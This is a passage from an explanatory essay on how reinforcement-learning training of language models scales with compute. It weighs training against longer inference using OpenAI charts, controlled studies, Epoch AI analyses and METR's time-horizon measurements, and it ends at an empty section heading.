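*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues from that difference in value that RL can work despite supplying few bits. RL training can bring strong gains in as few as ten rounds, which would be impossible if only the number of bits mattered. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token supplies far more information from the same text, yet works less well. The essay offers an explanation it calls speculative, that most of the information in next-token prediction concerns wording that has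 no effect on success, and this obscures the information that does. It agrees with Ord that the shortage of bits is real. RL training can therefore refine a model that is already close to succeeding, but it could not teach a model language from nothing. Developers bring models closer to succeeding beforehand with "mid-training", which is further next-token prediction on text that resembles the target work.

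### What the training changes

Both accounts imply that RL training should improve the skills it rewards much more than others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 48,000 mathematics problems. Its score on the 2024 papers of AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 14% to 33%. Its score fell from 31% to 23% on a test of tool use and from 66% to 60% on a test of following instructions. But its score on a planning test rose from 54% to 66%, and when the researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 the same mathematics training, it improved at tool use. The gains from RL training therefore tend to be narrow, but how narrow they are varies with the model.

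Researchers also disagree about whether RL training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Cheng and colleagues tested this by having a model attempt each problem 1,024 times, both before and after training. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 73% to 87%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.6%. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, the single-attempt success rate rose from 4% to 10%, and the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

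*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in small models trained on chess. On easy puzzles, RL training mostly increased how often the models chose good moves that they already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led them to make correct moves that they had almost never made before, and sometimes reinforced wrong moves.

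The distinction may matter less to a user than it seems. On AIME 2024, Cheng's trained model was right 33% of the time with a single attempt, about as often as the original model was right at least once in four attempts. The trained model needs a quarter of the inference compute, and nobody has to pick the right answer out of four.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Both of OpenAI's o1 charts show scores on AIME. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each chart covers an almost exactly 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep.

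To compare the two directly, Ord asked how much more RL training it would take to go from 20% to 80%. The answer depends slightly on whether the curve is a straight line or an S-curve.

| | Inference compute | RL training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after a 100-fold increase | 20% → 80% | 33% → 66% |
| Points gained per tenfold increase | 30 | 16.5 |
| Odds of success multiply, per tenfold increase, by | 4 | 2 |
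| Tenfold steps from 20% to 80%, on a straight line | 2 | 3.6 |
| Tenfold steps from 20% to 80%, on an S-curve | 2 | 4.0 |

If scores rise in a straight line, by 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL training, then going from 20% to 80% takes about 3.6 such increases, or about 4,300 times as much training. If they follow an S-curve, the odds of success have to rise 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1. The odds double with each tenfold increase in training, so this takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much training. Ord uses 10,000, the larger and rounder figure. By the same reading, ten times the RL training improves scores about as much as three times the inference compute.

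The launch video for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, charted scores on another version of AIME over a wider range of training compute. Training for o1 covered three tenfold increases, and training for o3 covered one more. Over the four increases, the score rose from about 26% to 88%. Each tenfold increase added an average of 15.5 points, or slightly more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, so the trend continued through the additional increase. Repeating Ord's calculation with these figures gives a compute increase of between 4,500-fold and 7,400-fold.

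Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts for a tenfold difference in RL training. Likewise, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on a test of software work and one of graduate-level science. The GPT-5 comparison is much weaker evidence, because Ord had no figure for that model's RL training and inferred the tenfold increase from the pattern itself.

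The shortage of information per attempt can't fully explain the shallow slope. If RL training always needed 10,000 times as much compute as some other method to learn the same thing, its line on a logarithmic chart would be four factors of ten further to the right but just as steep. A shallower line means the disadvantage grows during training. This can happen if the model learns to reason at greater length, so that each round of attempts takes more compute than the last.

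### What the next tenfold increase costs

Poor returns didn't matter much at first because RL training used so little compute. In the table, pre-training compute is 1 and RL compute rises tenfold with each row. According to Ord's interpretation, each tenfold increase brings the same improvement in performance.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Total multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 |
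| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 |

The first tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total training cost. Ord notes that this is a bargain for a developer who would otherwise have the model write three times as many tokens for every customer. Once RL training costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

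A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached that point. In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it but were probably close. He estimated that RL training had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total cost by up to about 500,000. Ord expected that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

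Epoch AI reached a similar view when it explained why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that tripling the compute for post-training (everything after pre-training) would soon mean roughly tripling the whole budget, so post-training compute could not keep growing rapidly for much more than a year.

More RL training may still be worthwhile when it is no longer cheap. Suppose a developer must choose between ten times the RL training and three times the tokens per answer. In the table's third row, the extra training adds 4.5 times the existing training cost, while the longer answers add twice the existing cost of serving customers. More training is therefore cheaper if serving the model over its lifetime costs more than 2.25 times as much as training it did, which is quite possible for a very popular model.

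### Controlled studies of RL training

OpenAI's charts come from models whose training nobody outside the company can inspect. Khatri and colleagues, who worked at Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on experiments in which they could vary one thing at a time. They describe the pass rate R after an amount of RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

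R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL training, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. When B is 2, the model has made 20% of its eventual gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. When B is 1, those figures are 33%, 67% and 80%.

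The researchers mainly tested whether the early part of a run could predict the rest. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to the first 50,000. The pass rate in the second half closely followed the forecast. A forecast for a larger model, fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and tested up to 45,000, also held.

The researchers then compared methods and found that some changes affected the ceiling, while many others mainly affected how fast the model approached it. Doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the difference of about 0.02 between identical runs. A method that led early could also finish behind. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its improvement at first but raised its ceiling.

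The formula applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and a developer that reaches a performance ceiling can change both. The larger model passed the smaller one's best result with a sixth of its RL compute.

Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a simpler alternative, the straight line on a logarithmic axis:

R = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

Here b is the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. The two formulas fitted the first 200 rounds of training about equally well, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Their predictions diverge only later, so the researchers continued the run to round 350, using nearly twice as much compute as in the first 200 rounds.

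They did this for two versions of the Qwen model, one trained only on mathematics and one also trained on 5,000 programming problems. The mathematics-only version's scores stayed closer to the straight line. The other version's scores began to flatten, so the line increasingly overestimated them. Forecasts were generally accurate for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning. The table gives the scores at round 200 and the slopes of the fitted lines, converted to points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours.

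| Benchmark | Before RL | After mathematics | After mathematics and programming | Slope, mathematics | Slope, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76% | 87% | 88% | 6 | 7 |
| AIME 2024 | 14% | 33% | 46% | 13 | 22 |
| AIME 2025 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 9 | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29% | 35% | 37% | 3 | 4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54% | 66% | 72% | 10 | 13 |

The AIME 2024 slopes fall on either side of the 16.5 points that Ord read from OpenAI's chart, which suggests that his reading was close for that kind of test. The fits also support the idea that longer attempts flatten the curve. The slopes are 28% to 46% steeper when measured against rounds of training instead of GPU-hours, because attempts grew longer and later rounds took more compute.

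Both studies tested their forecasts over small increases in compute, such as a doubling. Even the forecast for the larger model in the Meta study covered less than a 3.2-fold increase. Ord's argument concerns increases of 10,000-fold or more, over which the straight line and the S-curve predict very different results.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that when a model can already solve a task by working longer, letting it do so is often a more efficient use of compute than more RL training. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because the result depends on details that outsiders don't know.

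The figure is very sensitive to the slope. If Ord misread the RL chart by three points at each end and the score rose from 30% to 69%, the straight-line estimate drops from about 4,300-fold to 1,200-fold. If the score rose from 36% to 63%, the estimate is 28,000-fold. Cheng's two AIME 2024 slopes imply about 40,000-fold for the version trained on mathematics alone and 550-fold for the version trained on both mathematics and programming problems.

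Epoch AI also argues that the slope has probably improved. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests. At the time of o1 and o3, RL training was a small part of the total cost, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Developers have since acquired better and more varied training tasks.

Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases in compute needed from four to two, so the total increase would be 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold. However, those experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a method that improves faster towards the same ceiling also reaches it sooner. The reply gives good reasons to distrust the exact number but does not establish that RL training now scales as well as inference.

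### What happened after October 2025

Ord forecast that RL training had room for about one more cheap tenfold increase. He also made the broader forecast that RL training was nearing its effective limit, so developers might lose the ability to turn more training compute into more capable models.

A few developers have disclosed how much compute they used.

| Model | Developer | RL compute as a share of pre-training |
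|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | more than 10% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 | Cursor | more than 100% (all post-training) |

Khatri and colleagues give the figure for R1-Zero, and Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, reports DeepSeek's statement about V3.2. Going from 3.75% to 10% would have added only about 6% to the total cost. DeepSeek (2025) credits the larger budget, along with a sound training method, for performance comparable to GPT-5's. At the end of 2025, then, DeepSeek, a leading developer of open-weight models, was still in the part of the table where more RL training adds little to the total cost.

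Composer 1.5 is a better test because it reached the end of that part. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, scaled up RL training 20-fold on the same pre-trained model it had used for its previous release. Performance kept rising, with the largest gains on difficult tasks. If nearly all the post-training was RL, total training compute roughly doubled. Under Ord's rule, a 20-fold increase in RL training would raise a score of 50% to about 71%. Cursor used its own internal benchmark, so outsiders can't compare the slope with the one in OpenAI's charts, but RL training was clearly still improving performance when it overtook pre-training.

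Developers also behaved as if more RL training was worth paying for. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the simulated workplaces and checkable tasks in which agents train. Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis wrote in January that increases in RL compute were producing major gains in capability. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps.

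OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best models had reached 94% by September 2026, which multiplies the odds of success by about 42. If Ord's AIME slopes applied to FrontierMath, achieving this through RL training alone would have required about 250,000 times as much RL compute, which was impossible for developers already using nearly as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Achieving it only by having models work longer on each problem would have required about 500 times the inference compute.

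Working longer explains only part of the gains, because the models themselves also improved. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, later models solved many more FrontierMath problems than earlier ones on the same budgets, though the tests used only 12 problems.

Ord's forecast about cost has held up fairly well, since it is mostly arithmetic. A developer that already uses as much compute for RL training as for pre-training has to pay several times as much for the next tenfold increase in RL training. His broader forecast looks wrong. Developers have continued to produce much more capable models through training of some kind, and Cursor kept getting gains from RL training as it raised post-training compute above pre-training compute.

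### Why progress does not identify its cause

None of this shows how much of the improvement came from RL compute. Between releases, a developer may change the pre-training, the RL tasks, the RL method, the amount of RL compute and the number of tokens the model uses per answer. The score reflects all of these changes.

More pre-training also makes RL training more effective. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess because they could control everything the models learned from. They pre-trained models of different sizes on records of human games and then gave them RL training on puzzles, in 36 combinations. Models with more pre-training started from a higher score and gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The researchers found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model that they pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Rush at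 Cursor likewise reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better next-token prediction before RL training led to better results after it.

When inputs interact like this, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a weak base model scores 20% before RL training and 30% after it, while a stronger one scores 25% before and 40% after. A developer that moves from the weak model without RL training to the strong model with it gains 20 percentage points. RL accounts for 10 of those points, or half the gain, if we count it first, but 15, or three-quarters, if we count the better base model first.

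The interaction also changes how a developer should divide its compute between pre-training and RL training. For each total amount of compute, Shen and colleagues looked for the split that gave the best chess results. In their smallest model in this test, with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. When the total was small, a better base model helped more than extra RL training. If language models behave the same way, the rapid growth of RL training since 2024 may partly reflect how good the base models had become.

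## Dividing the gains between better training and longer work

RL training may raise a model's score even when the model uses the same number of tokens as before, which is the gain at equal tokens. Training may also enable the model to make good use of far more tokens, and the further rise in its score from using them is the gain from longer work.

The split matters because the developer pays for training once, while longer answers raise the cost of every use. According to Ord, leading developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them by 2025, so a rise in the cost of each use mattered more.

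The split between better training and longer work also affects what a chip is worth. When a model improves without using more tokens, each hour of chip time produces better work. Longer work uses more chip time, so it adds value only if customers pay for that extra time.

### Ord's measurement

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord measured both gains for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To do this, Ord had to guess which model it had started from. Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its "extended thinking" mode as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ord used the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

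Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against its token budgets, with tokens on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through them. The gain at equal tokens is the distance from the older model's score up to this line, at the number of tokens the older model used. The gain from longer work is the rise along the line from there to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score. He did this for the hardest problems in MATH (high-school competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and a mock version of AIME.

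| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer work (points) | Share from longer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer work used about 30 times as many tokens and added about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the length of the trained model's answers would add about as much as the six points gained from training.

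The mock AIME result is the least reliable, because a straight line gives a poor estimate when scores are as close to zero as the older model's were. Ord reports that with any reasonable S-curve, the gain at equal tokens is still much smaller than the gain from using more tokens. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had better pre-training than the older model, that explains some of the gain at equal tokens, and the part due to RL training was even smaller.

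### Why Epoch AI's estimate was about half

Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had compared the same two models and attributed about half of the improvement to training. They measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one's score. Their central estimate for the whole improvement was about tenfold, with individual results ranging from no gain to 100-fold. If a tenfold gain is split evenly, training and longer work each contribute a factor of about 3.2, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10.

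To isolate the effect of training, Ho and Berg switched off extended thinking and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor. They note that the newer model still wrote two to three times as many tokens. On Ord's line for MATH, that much extra length adds six to nine points. Counting those points as gains from training instead of longer work would raise training's share from 18% to between 35% and 44%, so the difference in tokens explains most of the disagreement on that benchmark.

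The split also depends on whether gains are measured in compute or in percentage points. On an S-curve, one tenfold increase in compute might raise a model's score from 6% to 20%, and the next from 20% to 50%. The two gains are equal in compute, but the first is 14 points and the second is 30. Ord's method is better suited to the question of who pays, because it counts all the extra tokens as longer work.

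### Evidence from newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and Anthropic has released several generations since. No public study appears to have repeated Ord's calculation on a frontier model from 2026. Ord expected outsiders to have trouble doing so, because successive public models differ in much more than their RL training, and comparing them would overstate the gain at equal tokens.

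Training of all kinds has clearly helped newer models do better with the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report that later models begin to solve tasks at lower token budgets, and they also found gains in reach and reliability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about five million that December. This saving is nearly ninefold, while Ord's MATH figures imply a twofold saving from the first round of RL training. However, the tests are different, and much of GPT-5.2's advantage may come from better pre-training.

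Longer work also adds a lot. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off shows how much, since the training stays the same. *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 55 on a combined index of benchmarks without reasoning and 71 with it. Its token use rose from 7.4 million to 160 million, so it gained about 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The score of 55 already includes whatever RL training had added at the lower token count.

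Industry-wide trends can't show how much of the gains came from better training and how much from longer work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that performance jumped when reasoning models appeared, and that these models then improved two to three times as fast as others. But developers began using more RL training, more inference compute and long chains of reasoning within the same few months.

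### Gains that need both

Even better data would not settle how to divide the gains between training and longer work. Ord's 28 points on MATH come from giving the trained model 30 times as many tokens. The untrained model could not have used those tokens as well, so some of the points depend on having both the training and the tokens. The credit each gets depends on which we add first, as it does with pre-training and RL training.

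Nobody has measured how much the untrained model would have gained from 30 times the tokens, so the table shows how the 34-point total gain divides under four assumptions.

| Untrained model's gain from 30 times the tokens | Credit to training if added first | Credit to training if added second | Points that need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 34 | 28 |
| 10 | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| 20 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
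| 28 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the untrained model would have gained 10 points from the extra tokens, for example, then adding the tokens first attributes 10 points to them and 24 to training. When we add training first, it accounts for only six points. Averaging the two orders, a common rule for dividing joint gains, gives training 15 points. Across the table, this average ranges from six to 20 points, or 18% to 59% of the total. Ord's division is therefore correct for one order, and an even split is also defensible.

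The untrained model's gain depends on whether it uses the tokens to write one very long answer, which may help little, or to make many separate attempts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, using small open-weight models before and after RL training. They compared the two versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500 under 24 ways of sampling answers, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained version did better under all 24 when each version had one, two or four attempts per problem, but with 16 attempts the untrained version did at least as well under 13.

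Sun and colleagues then allowed the untrained model more attempts than the trained one, along with other search methods, and fitted the formula

N_untrained ≈ α × N_trained^β

where each N is a number of attempts and the two versions solve equal shares of the problems. On MATH500, β was below one, so the untrained model's disadvantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. If α were 4 and β were 0.5, for instance, it would need four attempts to match one by the trained model, eight to match four, and 16 to match 16. On GPQA and a test of following instructions, it needed a nearly constant multiple of the trained model's attempts. The formula's predictions for the seven-billion-parameter model missed the trained version's scores by an average of 3.4 points.

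These results suggest that much of the benefit of RL training for small models is that they need fewer attempts. The results apply only when someone can pick out the right answer, and they count attempts, which may differ in length. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made the stronger claim that the untrained model already contains all of the trained model's successful lines of reasoning. It found that RL training raised average scores but reduced the share of problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. The claim about lines of reasoning does not always hold. Cheng's trained model solved many BoxNet puzzles that the original had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, and Sun and colleagues cite work in which prolonged RL training had a similar effect.

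A commenter on Ord's essay about RL scaling made the same point with an example. By Ord's rule, 10,000 times the RL training improves performance as much as 100 times the inference compute. Grok 4 had probably received at least that much more RL training than its earliest versions, but the commenter thought a version without the extra training could not match the finished model by working 100 times longer, because training raises the level at which performance stops improving with more inference compute. AISI's FrontierMath results, in which the two oldest models levelled off first, are consistent with this.

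Ord replied that he agreed RL training makes longer work possible, and that most of its benefit came from this. His concern was that developers who pay for the training must still pay for the longer work each time the model is used. Both positions are consistent with the MATH figures. Without RL training, a developer would lose between six and 34 points, depending on what the untrained model could do with more tokens. However we divide the credit between training and longer work, a customer who wants all 34 points has to buy 30 times as many tokens.

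### How much inference replaces a tenfold increase in training

An exchange rate between training and inference measures how much more inference a less trained model needs to match a more trained model's score, which avoids having to divide credit between the two. The main estimates cover total training compute, most of which has historically been pre-training, so they measure something different from the o1 charts.

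Ruiloba Portilla made the most recent estimate during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, but the ban would achieve less if developers could make up for it by running smaller models for longer. To study this, Ruiloba Portilla combined published scores and token counts from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

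Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and by tokens used, averaged the ten best scores in each group, and estimated how many tokens models at each level of training compute needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ calculations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He reports that increasing training compute by one order of magnitude is equivalent to increasing inference by 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. However, his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

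Earlier work found similar rates. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on the board game Hex. AlphaZero searches through possible moves before it plays, and Jones varied the amount of search separately from the amount of training. On the largest board, ten times as much training reduced the search needed for the same strength of play by a factor of about 15. Jones had expected improving play through training to take much more compute than improving it through search, and explained the result by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

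Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), by Villalobos and Atkinson, compared several techniques. For most language tasks, they expected that cutting training compute tenfold would require 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. They also reanalyzed AlphaCode, a programming system that generates many solutions and submits the ten most promising.

| Estimate | Task | Extra inference for a tenfold saving in training |
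|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond | 25-fold as stated, 14-fold from the token counts |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Reasoning over long documents | about 10-fold |
| Jones | Hex | about 15-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | 10-fold to 100-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Programming, ten submissions | about 28-fold |

The agreement is encouraging, but the 2026 figures are rough. Many of the training figures for private models are estimates, and the groups mix models of different ages. Newer models often use both more training compute and better methods, so some of the apparent benefit of compute may come from the methods.

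Each token also takes more computation on a larger model. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models took nine times as much compute to train as the smaller. It uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller, so each token takes about 1.4 times the computation. At that ratio, a smaller model that used 14 times as many tokens as a larger one would use only about ten times as much compute.

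The rate at which longer work can replace training varies with the task and with how good the model already is. The larger gpt-oss model scored higher than the smaller one at every level of token use, and its advantage in points gained per extra token tended to be greatest on the hardest benchmarks. So for this pair, longer work was a worse substitute for better training when the tasks were hard. In Villalobos and Atkinson's extension of Jones's Hex experiments, saving one tenfold increase in training took about 1.6 tenfold increases in search at a low level of play. At a high level, 1.1 tenfold increases in search could replace 1.6 in training.

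Small differences in the exchange rate between training and inference compound over several steps. Ord reads Jones and Epoch AI as implying that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. By his rule that RL training needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next through RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Jones's own rate gives 225 times the inference compute, which would lower the required increase to about 50,000-fold, still far more than was feasible.

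### An example

Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion to train a model that answers a question for one cent. It could instead spend $100 million on a model that needs 14 times the inference to do equally well, at 14 cents per answer. The second model saves $900 million in training but costs 13 cents more per answer, so it is cheaper overall only for the first 6.9 billion answers or so. At the 25-fold rate, the limit is 3.75 billion.

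A service that answers 100 million questions a day would pass the higher limit in about ten weeks, while a laboratory that needs a few million answers for its own research would stay far below it. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore predicted that companies would train their public models to run cheaply, and use much more inference only for internal work or a few customers.

How people will use a model also changes how its developer should train it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to 106 small models and gave each the same inference budget per question, so a model half the size got twice as many attempts. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the standard rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter recommends. They then trained such models and confirmed that they did better. However,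 they counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, and all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large models whose answers are hard to check.

Developers of large models have moved in the same direction, though they have other reasons to want cheap inference. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size the standard rule recommends.

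### Where substitution fails

On some tasks, longer work can't replace training. If a question depends on a specific fact that the model never learned, more reasoning won't supply it, though an agent with a search tool may find it. Villalobos and Atkinson leave such questions out of their general rate.

How much training inference can replace also depends on how easily answers can be checked. When a program can easily test every answer, as in some programming and formal mathematics, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the inference compute could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. They have low confidence in this estimate because it extrapolates well beyond their data. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its solutions, extra inference could replace only about a tenfold increase in training, because generating more solutions no longer helped after that.

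Most substitution between training and inference works only over a limited range. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, that range is often a few factors of ten, beyond which the returns diminish. At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, raising a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations to the level of one trained with 10²⁷ would take about 16,000 times the inference, if the rate held that far. He doubts that it would, because performance flattened in every period he examined. More training cannot always replace inference either. In Hex, larger models could not reach perfect play without more search, and no amount of training can reduce the search below a single step.

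Some tasks can't be solved with any amount of inference unless the model is trained further. According to Epoch AI, these include many of METR's agent tasks. RL training has made them feasible, largely by enabling models to work productively through long chains of reasoning and tool use. The tasks often require many steps, so even a well-trained agent needs many tokens to complete them.

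## What more compute buys agents on long tasks

A reasoning model that thinks longer about one question has only the information it started with. An agent uses much of its compute to get new information, for example by running tests, and to act on it. On a long task, it must also notice and undo its earlier mistakes and keep track of what it has already tried.

Keeping track of earlier steps can take a large part of an agent's compute, because a language model retains nothing between steps except the text it reads. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's history, and the agent rereads the whole history before every step. After 100 steps it has read about 5 million tokens, and after 1,000 steps about 500 million. If the agent keeps replacing older material with a summary, so that the history averages 80,000 tokens, it reads about 80 million tokens over 1,000 steps. But a summary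 may leave out something the agent later needs.

AISI gave its cybersecurity agents a tool that wrote such summaries. Raising the agents' budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve another 8% or so of the tasks.

### METR's time-horizon trend

METR found in March 2025 that the 50% time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and found faster recent progress. Among models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161), or about sevenfold growth a year. Among those released since 2024, it was 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

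The estimates in the table have risen quickly and become more uncertain. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others come from the January update.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
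| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite, so changing the tasks raised it by more than half. The same change lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. These revisions shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January figures may be slightly off.

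Some of the growth might overstate how much models improved. Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes, so a small improvement can move a model across that whole range. But the table suggests that this doesn't explain the recent pace. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a period that includes this range, the horizon doubled about every five and a half months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when the horizon was always above 30 minutes, it took less than four months to double.

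The human times are another weak point, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

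An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

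### Whether the tasks still measure the best models

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost every task in it. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, on the same day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, but the tests could not have detected much faster progress.

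METR's newer evidence is less precise about how many hours long a task agents can complete. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. The title of the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some of them were still growing exponentially. The evidence up to November 2026 therefore supports the direction of the trend well, but any exact time horizon for the strongest models is little more than a guess.

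### How much compute a longer task needs

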